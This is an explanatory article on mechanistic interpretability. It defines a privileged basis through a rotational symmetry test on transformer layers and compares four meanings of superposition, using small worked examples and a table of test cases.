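# Privileged bases and the definition of superposition in transformers

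## Features, neurons and the two activation spaces of a transformer

A neural network holds its intermediate results as lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, would like each number to stand for one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French or a word naming a city. This is rare in language models. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more properties than it has numbers, so the properties have to overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few properties are present at once.

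The standard account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data to see when superposition occurs. In one passage they describe it as networks representing more features than they have neurons. In another they write that it "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". The two descriptions agree in one part of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but differ in another. Whether they agree depends on whether the activation space has a privileged basis, which is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions.

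### One block of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

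Apertus, for example, is an open family of language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter version is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 blocks. The current release adds image and audio input, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, left the architecture unchanged, so these sizes still hold.

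Each block has two parts. Attention comes first and moves information between tokens, from the residual stream of one to that of another. The second part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately, and most of what follows concerns it. Write x for the residual stream when it reaches the MLP. The block first normalises x: it divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all 4,096, which keeps the overall size in a steady range, and applies learned scale factors. It then multiplies the result by a matrix W_in, which produces 21,504 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the 4,096 old ones. An activation function σ changes these numbers one at a time. A second matrix, W_out, turns the 21,504 results back into 4,096 numbers, and the block adds those to x. In one line:

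x_new = x + W_out σ( W_in norm(x) )

The activation function acts on each number separately, so the seventh output depends only on the seventh input. This matters more than the function's exact curve. Each output of the matrices W_in and W_out, by contrast, can depend on every input. The simplest common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Apertus uses a smoother function, xIELU. For a positive input z it returns α_p z² + 0.5z, and for a negative or zero input it returns α_n(e^z − 1) − α_n z + 0.5z, where training sets the constants α_p and α_n for each layer.

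The 21,504 numbers that come out of the activation function form the MLP hidden layer, and each coordinate of that layer is a neuron. Apertus 8B therefore has 21,504 neurons per block and 688,128 in all. This is the usual way to count neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models, also multiplies the number of layers by the width of the MLP hidden layer. The 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons.

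The hidden layer of Apertus is 5.25 times as wide as its residual stream, and the 70-billion-parameter version has the same ratio (43,008 to 8,192). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues give four as the typical figure. Part of the difference comes from matching parameter counts. Many recent models use a gated MLP, which has a third matrix that Apertus lacks. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared their design with a gated model, OLMo2, they widened the Apertus hidden layer by half to give both models the same number of parameters. In both designs, the hidden layer is several times wider than the residual stream.

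### Vectors, bases and rotation in two dimensions

The rest of the argument uses a little geometry. On a sheet of paper with one axis pointing east and another pointing north, an arrow that starts where the axes cross and ends 3 units east and 4 units north is the vector (3, 4). By the Pythagorean theorem, its length is 5. The two axes form a basis because every arrow on the sheet can be written in exactly one way as a combination of a distance east and a distance north. Other pairs of axes would also work, but a basis for the sheet always has two axes, which is why the sheet is called two-dimensional.

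The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Since (1, 0) has length 1, this is how far (3, 4) extends in the direction of (1, 0). Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero, as it is for (3, 4) and (4, −3), where 12 − 12 = 0.

If we keep both arrows fixed and turn the axes until the first axis lies along the arrow (3, 4), that arrow's coordinates become (5, 0), and the other's change from (4, −3) to (0, −5). All four numbers have changed, but both lengths are still 5 and the inner product is still 0. We call any change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles a rotation, including mirror images. Coordinates therefore depend on the choice of axes, but lengths and inner products stay the same under any rotation.

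The same geometry applies in 4,096 dimensions. A plane has at most two mutually orthogonal directions, and a 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096. But if the directions only need to be nearly orthogonal, with inner products below some small fixed bound, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, and superposition depends on these additional directions.

### Features as directions

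A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value on each input. Researchers dispute the exact criterion, but most work on superposition shares an assumption about the form that features take, the linear representation hypothesis. It assigns to each feature i a fixed vector w_i, its feature direction. When the feature is present, the activation contains w_i scaled by the feature's value f_i, and the whole activation is the sum of these contributions:

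a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n

Here n is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions of the space that holds them. If the feature directions are the columns of an m-by-n matrix W, the same sum is a = Wf.

A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had their own direction. The hypothesis requires only that the last step, from the features' values to the activation, be a weighted sum. A feature such as whether a text is sarcastic may still be a very complicated function of the text's words.

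The evidence mostly supports this assumption. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on how researchers use these terms, points to two techniques that would be hard to explain without it. Linear probes read a property off an activation using only a weighted sum, and activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. As evidence against the assumption, the essay cites an experiment by the company Conjecture on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Multiplying all the activations of one intermediate layer by the same factor could change the label the classifier gave to a picture, in one case from cougar to fire screen. If only directions carried meaning, this scaling should make the representation of the cougar stronger or weaker but leave the label unchanged. The essay concludes that networks probably use some non-linear representations,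 but that linear ones may account for the vast majority of their behaviour.

Back on the sheet of paper, suppose that "the text is French" has the direction w_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and "the text is inside a quotation" has the direction w_2 = (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal. An input on which the first feature has value 2 and the second has value 1 gives the activation

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2)

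Neither coordinate of (0.4, 2.2) equals either feature's value, but the vector's inner product with w_1 is 2 and with w_2 is 1, which recovers both values exactly.

We can add a third feature, "the text mentions Lisbon", with the direction w_3 = (1, 0). In two dimensions, no third direction can be orthogonal to both of the first two. If only the Lisbon feature is present, with value 1, the activation is (1, 0). Reading along w_1 then gives 0.6, although the text contains no French, and reading along w_2 gives −0.8. These errors are called interference. A threshold could discard them, but it would also discard real features with small values.

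The error caused by interference depends on how often features occur together, and therefore on how sparse they are. A feature is sparse if its value is zero on most inputs. In the artificial data of *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If S = 0.99 and the features are independent, two given features are both active on one input in ten thousand, and on average fewer than one of 80 features is active. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network learned orthogonal directions for the two most important and dropped the other three. It stored more than two when the features were sparse, despite the resulting interference.

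Token identity is an extreme case of sparsity in a full-sized model. The first Apertus models have a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. In the smaller model, each token has its own starting vector in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. That is 32 vectors per dimension, so they cannot all be orthogonal. But each position holds only one token, so at the start of the stream no vector contains more than one token identity. Apertus 1.5, which adds codes for images and audio, accepts 266,440 tokens, or 65 per dimension of the smaller model.

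### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers became interested in superposition because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features. The essay on polysemanticity mentions vision models in which a single neuron fires on both "poetry" and "dice". If each neuron responded to only one feature, a researcher could label the neurons and read the network's algorithm off the connections between them.

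Neurons in language models also seem hard to interpret. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, only 5,203 explanations, under 2 percent, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The remaining neurons are not necessarily all polysemantic, because some may follow no pattern that a person or GPT-4 can describe briefly.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. Every feature direction must use at least one neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, some neuron must serve two or more features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as the French-and-quotation example shows. If its two coordinates are two neurons, each neuron responds to both features because the features lie at an angle to the axes, even though there are only two features and both can be read perfectly.

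The essay also describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers p and q. A natural method uses the identity pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4, and a neuron that helps compute the first square will respond to a large p or a large q. It looks polysemantic to someone who varies one input at a time, but the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. Superposition is therefore one explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, and probably the right one for a good share of cases. The essay acknowledges that it has no demonstration in a real model of polysemantic neurons without superposition.

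### Where there are no neurons to count

Neurons belong to the MLP hidden layer. The activation function acts on each coordinate of this layer separately, which gives each one a distinct role. The layer has as many neurons as dimensions (21,504 in Apertus 8B), so "more features than neurons" and "more features than dimensions" set the same threshold there.

The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, because layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices that mix all the coordinates. A symmetry test can make this claim exact. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore reserves the word "neuron" for spaces with a privileged basis. Under this usage the residual stream has no neurons, so the phrase "more features than neurons" does not literally apply to it. Training can still make some residual coordinates stand out, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer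 Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found.

If features have to share dimensions anywhere in a transformer, it is surely in the residual stream, and researchers often talk about superposition there. Elhage and colleagues considered the middle of a 50-layer transformer whose hidden layers are four times as wide as its residual stream. The neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons in the layers above, and information has to pass between them through the stream "in superposition". For Apertus 8B, the same calculation gives 84 to 1.

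A definition of superposition that counts neurons can give a different answer from one that counts dimensions. Suppose that Apertus 8B represented 10,000 features, each with a direction in the residual stream and another in some MLP hidden layer. That is far fewer than the hidden layer's 21,504 neurons, but more than twice the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Someone who applied "more features than neurons" to the residual stream, using the neuron count of the neighbouring MLP, would wrongly conclude that the stream represents these features without superposition.

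Counting dimensions avoids that mistake, because a space has the same number of dimensions whichever axes one picks. But a count may not capture everything people mean by superposition. The idea was first applied to polysemantic neurons, which exist only relative to particular axes. Interference depends on inner products, which rotations preserve but some other changes of coordinates do not. Counting features also requires deciding what a feature is. How far can superposition be defined without a basis, and what does such a definition still assume?

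## Privileged basis as a broken symmetry

Before asking whether superposition needs a privileged basis, we need to define exactly what it means for an architecture to make some axes special. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues suggest a definition by imagining that we multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so the new model gives the same output on every input, although its embeddings have different coordinates. The old coordinates therefore had no special role in what the model computed.

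The same test works for any activation space. We choose a rotation Q and change the weights that produce the activation so that it comes out rotated by Q. We then look for new weights, in the layers that use the activation, that restore the network's original function. These weights must fit the existing architecture, so we can't add a matrix or change an activation function. They must restore the function on every input, whatever the original weights were.

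We call a change of coordinates that passes this test a symmetry of the architecture. If every rotation passes, the architecture has no privileged basis. If something in the architecture breaks the rotational symmetry so that the only rotations that still pass are those that reorder or flip the axes, those axes are a privileged basis.

### The test on an MLP hidden layer

Suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU neurons. When W_in produces (1, −1), ReLU returns (1, 0). If we replace W_in with Q W_in, where Q rotates every vector 45 degrees anticlockwise, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0). This has no negative coordinate, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The original layer returned (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the result.

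No other choice of W_out can compensate for the rotation either, as two more inputs show. In the original layer, ReLU leaves (0, 0) unchanged and maps (−1, 1) to (0, 1). In the rotated layer, (0, 0) is still unchanged, but (−1, 1) becomes (−1.41, 0), which ReLU sets to (0, 0). W_out then receives the same vector for both inputs, and no matrix can map one vector to two different outputs.

On some inputs, the rotation doesn't change the layer's output. For example, (2, 1) rotates to (0.71, 2.12), passes through ReLU unchanged and rotates back to (2, 1), the same output as the original layer's. But the test requires the outputs to match on every input, so a single mismatch fails it.

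If we swap two rows of W_in and the matching two columns of W_out, the layer computes the same function with its neurons in a different order. ReLU also allows positive rescaling. Because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), we can double one row of W_in and halve the matching column of W_out without changing the function.

The only linear symmetries of ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and scale each by a positive factor. The layer's output has a kink wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so with two neurons the kinks lie along the two coordinate axes. A symmetry must map each axis to itself or to the other, so it can only swap or rescale them. It cannot flip an axis, because ReLU treats positive and negative values differently. Among rotations and reflections of the plane, the only symmetries are the identity and the reflection that swaps the two neurons.

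Smooth activation functions allow fewer symmetries. GELU, a common choice in language models, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.84 to 1.95, so rescaling is no longer a symmetry and only the reorderings remain. The same holds for xIELU, the activation function in Apertus, because doubling a positive input doubles the linear part of the function but quadruples the quadratic part.

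Many current models use gated layers instead. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write the hidden layer of such a model as σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux). The matrices G and U both multiply the input x, the activation function σ acts only on Gx, and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting vectors coordinate by coordinate. In SwiGLU, σ is Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

The coordinate-by-coordinate product alone breaks the rotational symmetry. Multiplying (1, 0) by (1, 1) this way gives (1, 0). If we first rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, their product is (0, 1), and rotating that back gives about (0.71, 0.71) rather than (1, 0).

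Reordering the neurons in a gated layer still leaves its output unchanged if the same reordering applies to the rows of G, the rows of U and the columns of the output matrix. Zhu and colleagues also multiply U by a non-zero constant and divide the output matrix by it, which again leaves the output unchanged. This works for each neuron separately, and the constant can be negative, so a SwiGLU neuron has a definite axis, but its sign and scale are arbitrary.

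### Rotating the residual stream

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues say that we could rotate the residual stream by rotating all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The argument follows the stream through the network and is easiest if we leave out normalisation at first.

Begin by replacing each token's starting vector e with Qe. Suppose that at some later depth the new stream is Qx where the original stream was x. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Q^T, the inverse of Q, on the right. For the MLP this gives

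(W_in Q^T)(Qx) = W_in x

so every neuron has exactly the value it had before. The matrices through which attention reads the stream change in the same way, and attention also computes what it did before.

Next, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left. If h is the MLP hidden layer after the activation function, the stream becomes

Qx + (Q W_out) h = Q(x + W_out h)

This is the original stream in rotated coordinates, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The unembedding matrix then turns the final stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This matrix reads from the stream, so we also multiply it by Q^T, and the scores are unchanged.

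The whole network has to share one rotation. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer's output is added to the residual stream, so the two must be in the same coordinates for their sum to be meaningful. If each layer replaced the stream instead, every layer could have its own rotation.

### What normalisation changes

Each block normalises the stream before reading it, so the argument holds only if norm(Qx) also equals Q norm(x). Apertus uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, and this is the vector's length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. Rotation preserves length, so it also preserves the root mean square. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) are the same vector in rotated axes, and both have a root mean square of 3.54. Dividing and then rotating therefore gives the same result as rotating and then dividing.

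The learned scale factors, or gains, do depend on the axes. With gains of 2 and 1, RMSNorm changes (1, −1) to (2, −1). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0). RMSNorm changes this to (2.83, 0), and rotating it back gives (2, −2) instead of (2, −1).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) removes the obstacle posed by RMSNorm's gains without changing the function the network computes. Applying the gains is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, and a reading matrix always follows, so SliceGPT combines the two into one matrix and sets the gains to 1. RMSNorm then commutes with every rotation, and the paper proves that the rotated network is equivalent to the original. *QuaRot* (2024) applies the same result to the two reading matrices of a gated MLP.

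Folding the gains into the matrices that follow them makes the symmetry exact. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) treats it as only approximate in real transformers, partly because of the gains, and that is correct for a network whose gains can't be folded. After folding, the rotated network doesn't need gains of 1. Zhu and colleagues give it arbitrary non-zero gains and build their reciprocals into the matrices that follow.

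LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. This changes (3, 1) to (1, −1). But rotating (3, 1) by 45 degrees, subtracting the average and rotating back gives (0, 1), so the subtraction does not commute with every rotation. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the subtraction distinguishes the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). It removes the part of the vector along this direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A single special direction is much less than a privileged basis, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many rotations keep the all-ones direction in place while moving the coordinate axes, and the subtraction commutes with all of them.

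Ashkboos and colleagues absorb the subtraction too, by centring everything that layers write to the stream. Suppose one layer writes (3, 1) and another writes (2, 6). Their sum is (5, 7), and subtracting its average gives (−1, 1). Centring each vector first gives (1, −1) and (−2, 2), which also sum to (−1, 1). So if we centre the token vectors, the writing matrices and their biases in advance, the stream always has an average of zero. LayerNorm then has nothing to subtract and reduces to RMSNorm with gains and offsets, which fold into the next layer.

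Gong and colleagues tested the symmetry on a small transformer with about a million random weights by measuring how much its next-token predictions changed. With RMSNorm and one shared rotation, the predictions essentially did not change, but they changed noticeably when each matrix had its own random rotation. Replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm, without absorbing the mean subtraction, caused only a very small change. This is weak evidence about trained models, because the coordinates of a randomly initialised stream average close to zero, so subtracting their mean has little effect.

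Normalisation also narrows the symmetry. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues write that we could transform the stream by any full-rank linear map, meaning any invertible matrix. That is true of a transformer without normalisation. With RMSNorm, the inverse matrix may not undo a stretch, because the stretch can change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4) and (4, 3) into (8, 3), which changes their lengths from 5 to 7.2 and 8.5. Halving the first coordinate after the norm restores both directions but leaves the first vector at 69 percent of its proper length and the second at 59 percent. A matrix that corrected both lengths would give the wrong direction for the sum of the original vectors, (7, 7).

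The only linear changes of coordinates that always pass are therefore rotations and a uniform rescaling of the whole stream. Rescaling passes because the norm's output does not depend on the overall scale of its input, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) likewise narrows the allowed matrices from invertible to orthogonal once its models include normalisation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) avoids this restriction by storing an extra matrix inside the norm that undoes the change of coordinates. This preserves the function but alters the architecture, so it does not pass the test.

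The symmetry can be used to compress trained models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream so that most of its variation falls in the leading coordinates, then delete the trailing ones. They removed up to 25 percent of Llama 2 70B's parameters while keeping 99 percent of its performance on zero-shot tasks. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so the loss comes entirely from the deletion.

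Zhu and colleagues show that a rotation can also disguise a copied model. An earlier detection method, which compares products of weight matrices, gave a similarity of 1.0 between Llama 2 7B and a fine-tuned version of it, Vicuna. After they rotated Vicuna and changed its gains, its outputs were as close to Llama's as before, but the similarity fell to 0.16. Three unrelated models scored between 0.09 and 0.13.

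### Architecture, optimiser and observed alignment

Researchers also use the phrase "privileged basis" for claims that this test cannot settle. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues, calls a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its axes. By this definition, tokens, attention patterns and MLP hidden layers have a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not. A 2023 paper by Elhage and colleagues treats unusually large values in a few residual coordinates as a sign that a trained model's residual stream has one. The two papers are compatible because the first is about what the architecture encourages and the second is about what training produced.

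The symmetry test depends only on the architecture. Its result holds for every setting of the weights, trained or untrained, so no measurement on a trained model can overturn it.

An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can privilege a basis even when the architecture does not. The natural test is to rotate a network's initial weights and train it on the same data. Training privileges no basis if the result is always the network that ordinary training would have produced, rotated in the same way. Zhu and colleagues state this condition for reorderings of neurons instead of rotations. Plain gradient descent and Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, both satisfy their version.

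Plain gradient descent still passes for rotations, but Adam fails because it scales the change in each weight separately. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves the weights along that line whichever axes we use. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves them along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and Adam changes only the first weight, which is a step along (3, 4) in the old axes.

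Learned gains also break the symmetry of training, even with plain gradient descent, because the optimiser adjusts one gain per coordinate. Folding the gains into the next matrix preserves what a finished network computes, but the folded network would train differently. A model with per-coordinate gains can therefore pass the architectural test and still develop preferred axes during training.

Sometimes "privileged" means only that the axes stand out in measurements, for instance because a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. "Aligned in the observed statistics" is a more precise name for this. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, and the architecture and training procedure both respect rotations, then every rotated copy of a trained network is as likely as the network itself, so no coordinate should stand out systematically. If the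 architecture respects rotations but the same alignment appears in one model after another, something in the initialisation or training must have broken the symmetry, and Elhage and colleagues suspect the Adam optimiser.

We can also remove observed alignment from the residual stream by rotating the trained model, without changing its outputs. We cannot do this in the MLP hidden layer, because rotating it would change what the layer computes. Comparisons between models have to allow for such rotations. Han compared 896-coordinate residual stream activations from the twelfth layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a rotated copy. The squared difference between them was about 700,000, although they contained the same information. A similarity measure based on inner products showed no difference.

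### Features need not follow the axes

An architecture can privilege a basis without any feature lying along it, because the activation function makes aligning features with the basis useful but doesn't guarantee it. The rotated ReLU layer above maps the input (−1, 1) to (0, 0). If the two coordinates are the values of two features, the negative value of one has erased the positive value of the other. When each feature lies along its own basis direction, ReLU acts on each value separately and preserves the positive one.

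Other computations favour other directions. The four-neuron network that multiplies p and q works because its neurons respond to p + q and p − q, so neither input has its own axis. A layer in superposition cannot align each feature with its own axis, because it has more features than axes.

When Elhage and colleagues first studied MLP hidden layers in language models, they found the neurons much harder to understand than attention. The exceptions were neurons about 5 percent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had seen good reasons to expect interpretable neurons, since the activation function should encourage features to align with neurons and the layer's greater width leaves more room for separate features.

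*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) calls a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. We can ask what the seventh neuron of an MLP hidden layer represents, even if it represents a mixture of unrelated features. The architecture gives us no reason to ask this about the seventh coordinate of the residual stream, because a rotated copy of the model computes the same function with a different seventh coordinate.

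## Four meanings of superposition, tested on small examples

Researchers use "superposition" for at least four different conditions. One compares the number of features with the number of neurons, and another compares it with the number of dimensions. A third concerns the angles between feature directions and whether the features remain readable. The loosest covers any feature that occupies more than one neuron. These conditions often hold together in a large model, so their differences are easy to miss, but a few features in two or three dimensions are enough to tell them apart.

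### Counting against neurons or against dimensions

Under the neuron-count definition, a layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has neurons. Under the dimension-count definition, it is in superposition if it represents more features than the space has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use the dimension count at the start of *Toy Models of Superposition*. They switch to the neuron count when they offer superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons and suggest that a small network imitates a larger one with many more neurons. They then return to dimensions so that the idea also covers word embeddings, which have no privileged basis and therefore, in their usage, no neurons.

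Later work uses both wordings, sometimes in the same text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own linear combination of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also compares the number of features with the number of neurons, but adds that the features correspond to an overcomplete set of directions, or more directions than the space has dimensions. Lawrence Chan's 2024 essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* compares the number of features with the number of neurons in its summary and with the number of dimensions in its main text.

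The two wordings probably arose because researchers met the problem in two settings, one of which was the study of vision models. Chan traces the modern discussion of polysemantic neurons to work on image classifiers, beginning with a 2013 paper by Szegedy and co-authors, who found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers who start from such a neuron will naturally ask how many features the neurons have to represent between them.

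The other place was word embeddings, where researchers look for directions such as gender and have no reason to examine any single coordinate. No activation function acts on the coordinates. For an embedding, holding more features than it has room for can only mean holding more features than it has dimensions.

In an MLP hidden layer, each neuron is one dimension, so the number of features per neuron equals the number per dimension. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and concentrated on 4,096 candidate features. If the layer represents all of them, it has eight features per neuron and eight per dimension.

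Elhage and colleagues also give a formal test that differs slightly from a count. They write that a linear representation exhibits superposition if the Gram matrix W^T W, the n-by-n table of inner products between the feature directions, is not invertible. This happens exactly when some combination of feature values, not all zero, produces an activation of zero.

Such a combination always exists when there are more features than dimensions, but it can also exist when there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose three feature directions in a three-dimensional space lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, so the matrix is not invertible, even though the space has a dimension for each feature. In effect, the test compares the number of features with the number of dimensions their directions span, not with the number of dimensions in the whole space.

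### Overlapping directions and recoverable values

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, add a requirement about reading the features back. They consider n features whose values follow some probability distribution, and a space with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. A decoder is any function that takes an activation and returns an estimate of every feature's value. A set of features is in superposition if it satisfies two clauses:

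1. Interference: every feature in the set has a non-zero inner product with at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

Here R² measures how well the decoder's estimate g_i matches the true value f_i:

R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − g_i)²] / Var(f_i)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. The constant ε is a tolerance, so with ε = 0.05 the decoder has to account for 95 percent of each feature's variance.

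Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same two clauses in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They define superposition by feature directions because neurons can become polysemantic even when features are orthogonal, if those features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. The idea of overlap is older than this definition, as Elhage and colleagues had already asked whether a model represents extra features "by storing them non-orthogonally".

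The recoverability clause provides a test of whether a space represents the features assigned to it. We could assign a million properties of text to a million directions in a plane, but on most inputs no decoder could tell which properties had produced the activation. If we only count features, we have to decide separately whether the plane represents all of them. Under the two-clause definition, we choose a tolerance and a distribution of feature values, then use the decoder's score to decide.

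The interference clause applies to each feature in the set, which can make it stricter than a dimension count. If we take the three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and add a fourth at right angles to the plane, four features share three dimensions, which satisfies the dimension count. But the fourth feature overlaps none of the others, so the set of four fails the interference clause and only the first three are in superposition.

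### Features spread over several neurons

Some researchers call a feature "in superposition" whenever it involves several neurons, even if the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. This alignment usage is close to the word's meaning in physics. In a note to Chan's essay, Jason Gross explains that a quantum particle can be in a superposition of being "here" and being "there", although nobody ever observes it in both places. Its state combines the states that an observer can see. If neurons are what we observe, then a feature that combines two neurons is in superposition in the physicist's sense, regardless of how many features there are.

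Chan replies that the word has a narrower meaning in interpretability. He wrote the essay because he kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who equated polysemanticity with superposition, which in his experience led to confused research proposals. A forum discussion, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, distinguishes a neuron doing more than one thing from a feature involving more than one neuron, two observations that the alignment usage tends to merge.

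A representation can be spread across several neurons without being in superposition. Suppose a network has to represent one coloured shape at a time, with four colours and four shapes to choose from. If it used 16 neurons, one for each combination, a red circle would activate one. If it used eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, a red circle would activate two. The second code is more distributed, but each neuron still has one clear meaning. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread attributes the saving in neurons to composition, the use of independent features for colour and shape, and distinguishes it from superposition. It adds that maximal superposition is possible only without composition.

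Elhage and colleagues define alignment separately from superposition. They call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction is a basis vector, with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest, and partially basis-aligned if each direction uses only a few coordinates. Both kinds of alignment require a privileged basis, but superposition in their sense does not.

### Five test cases

We apply all four meanings to the same small arrangements. The coordinates are neurons in a gated MLP hidden layer, where a neuron's output can be positive or negative. All feature directions have length 1. Each feature independently has the value 1 on 1 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the tolerance ε is 0.05.

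| Arrangement | Feature directions | More features than neurons? | More features than dimensions? | Overlapping and recoverable? | Any feature spread over several neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two features on two axes | (1, 0), (0, 1) | No | No | No | No |
| (b) The same pair rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | No | No | No | Yes |
| (c) Three features 120 degrees apart in a plane | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
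| (d) Four features at plus and minus two axes | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (e) Two features 60 degrees apart in three dimensions | (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.87, 0) | No | No | Yes, if we apply only the two clauses | Yes |

The two count columns match in every row, as they always do when the coordinates are neurons. The other two columns differ from the counts and from each other.

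**The rotated pair** makes both neurons polysemantic, as the French and quotation features did earlier. Its directions are orthogonal, though, so a decoder can read both values exactly. The features are in superposition only under the alignment usage. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show that an arrangement can look shared without meeting their interference clause.

If these two features were in the residual stream, the rows for the original and rotated pairs would describe the same arrangement in different coordinates. A rotated copy of the model computes the same function, so the architecture gives no reason to prefer one row over the other. The alignment column would be meaningless, and the neuron column would not apply because the residual stream has no neurons. The dimension and overlap columns would not change.

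**Opposite directions on an axis.** Four features lie in the positive and negative directions of two axes. Unlike in the rotated pair, there are twice as many features as neurons, but each feature uses only one neuron. The first neuron is polysemantic because its positive values indicate one feature and its negative values another, although neither feature is spread across neurons. Under the strict definition of Elhage and colleagues, only the two positive directions are basis-aligned, because a vector such as (−1, 0) is not a basis vector. But all four features lie along an axis, so the alignment usage does not detect that the neurons are shared.

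A decoder can read the first neuron with two ReLUs, one for its value and one for the negative of its value. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and the decoder reports neither. Both are rarely present together when features are sparse. Neel Nanda's glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calculates that if each feature is present 1 percent of the time, the arrangement is useful about 2 percent of the time and fails 0.01 percent of the time.

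For yes-or-no features like these, each present with probability p, Shi and colleagues show that the ReLU decoder achieves

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

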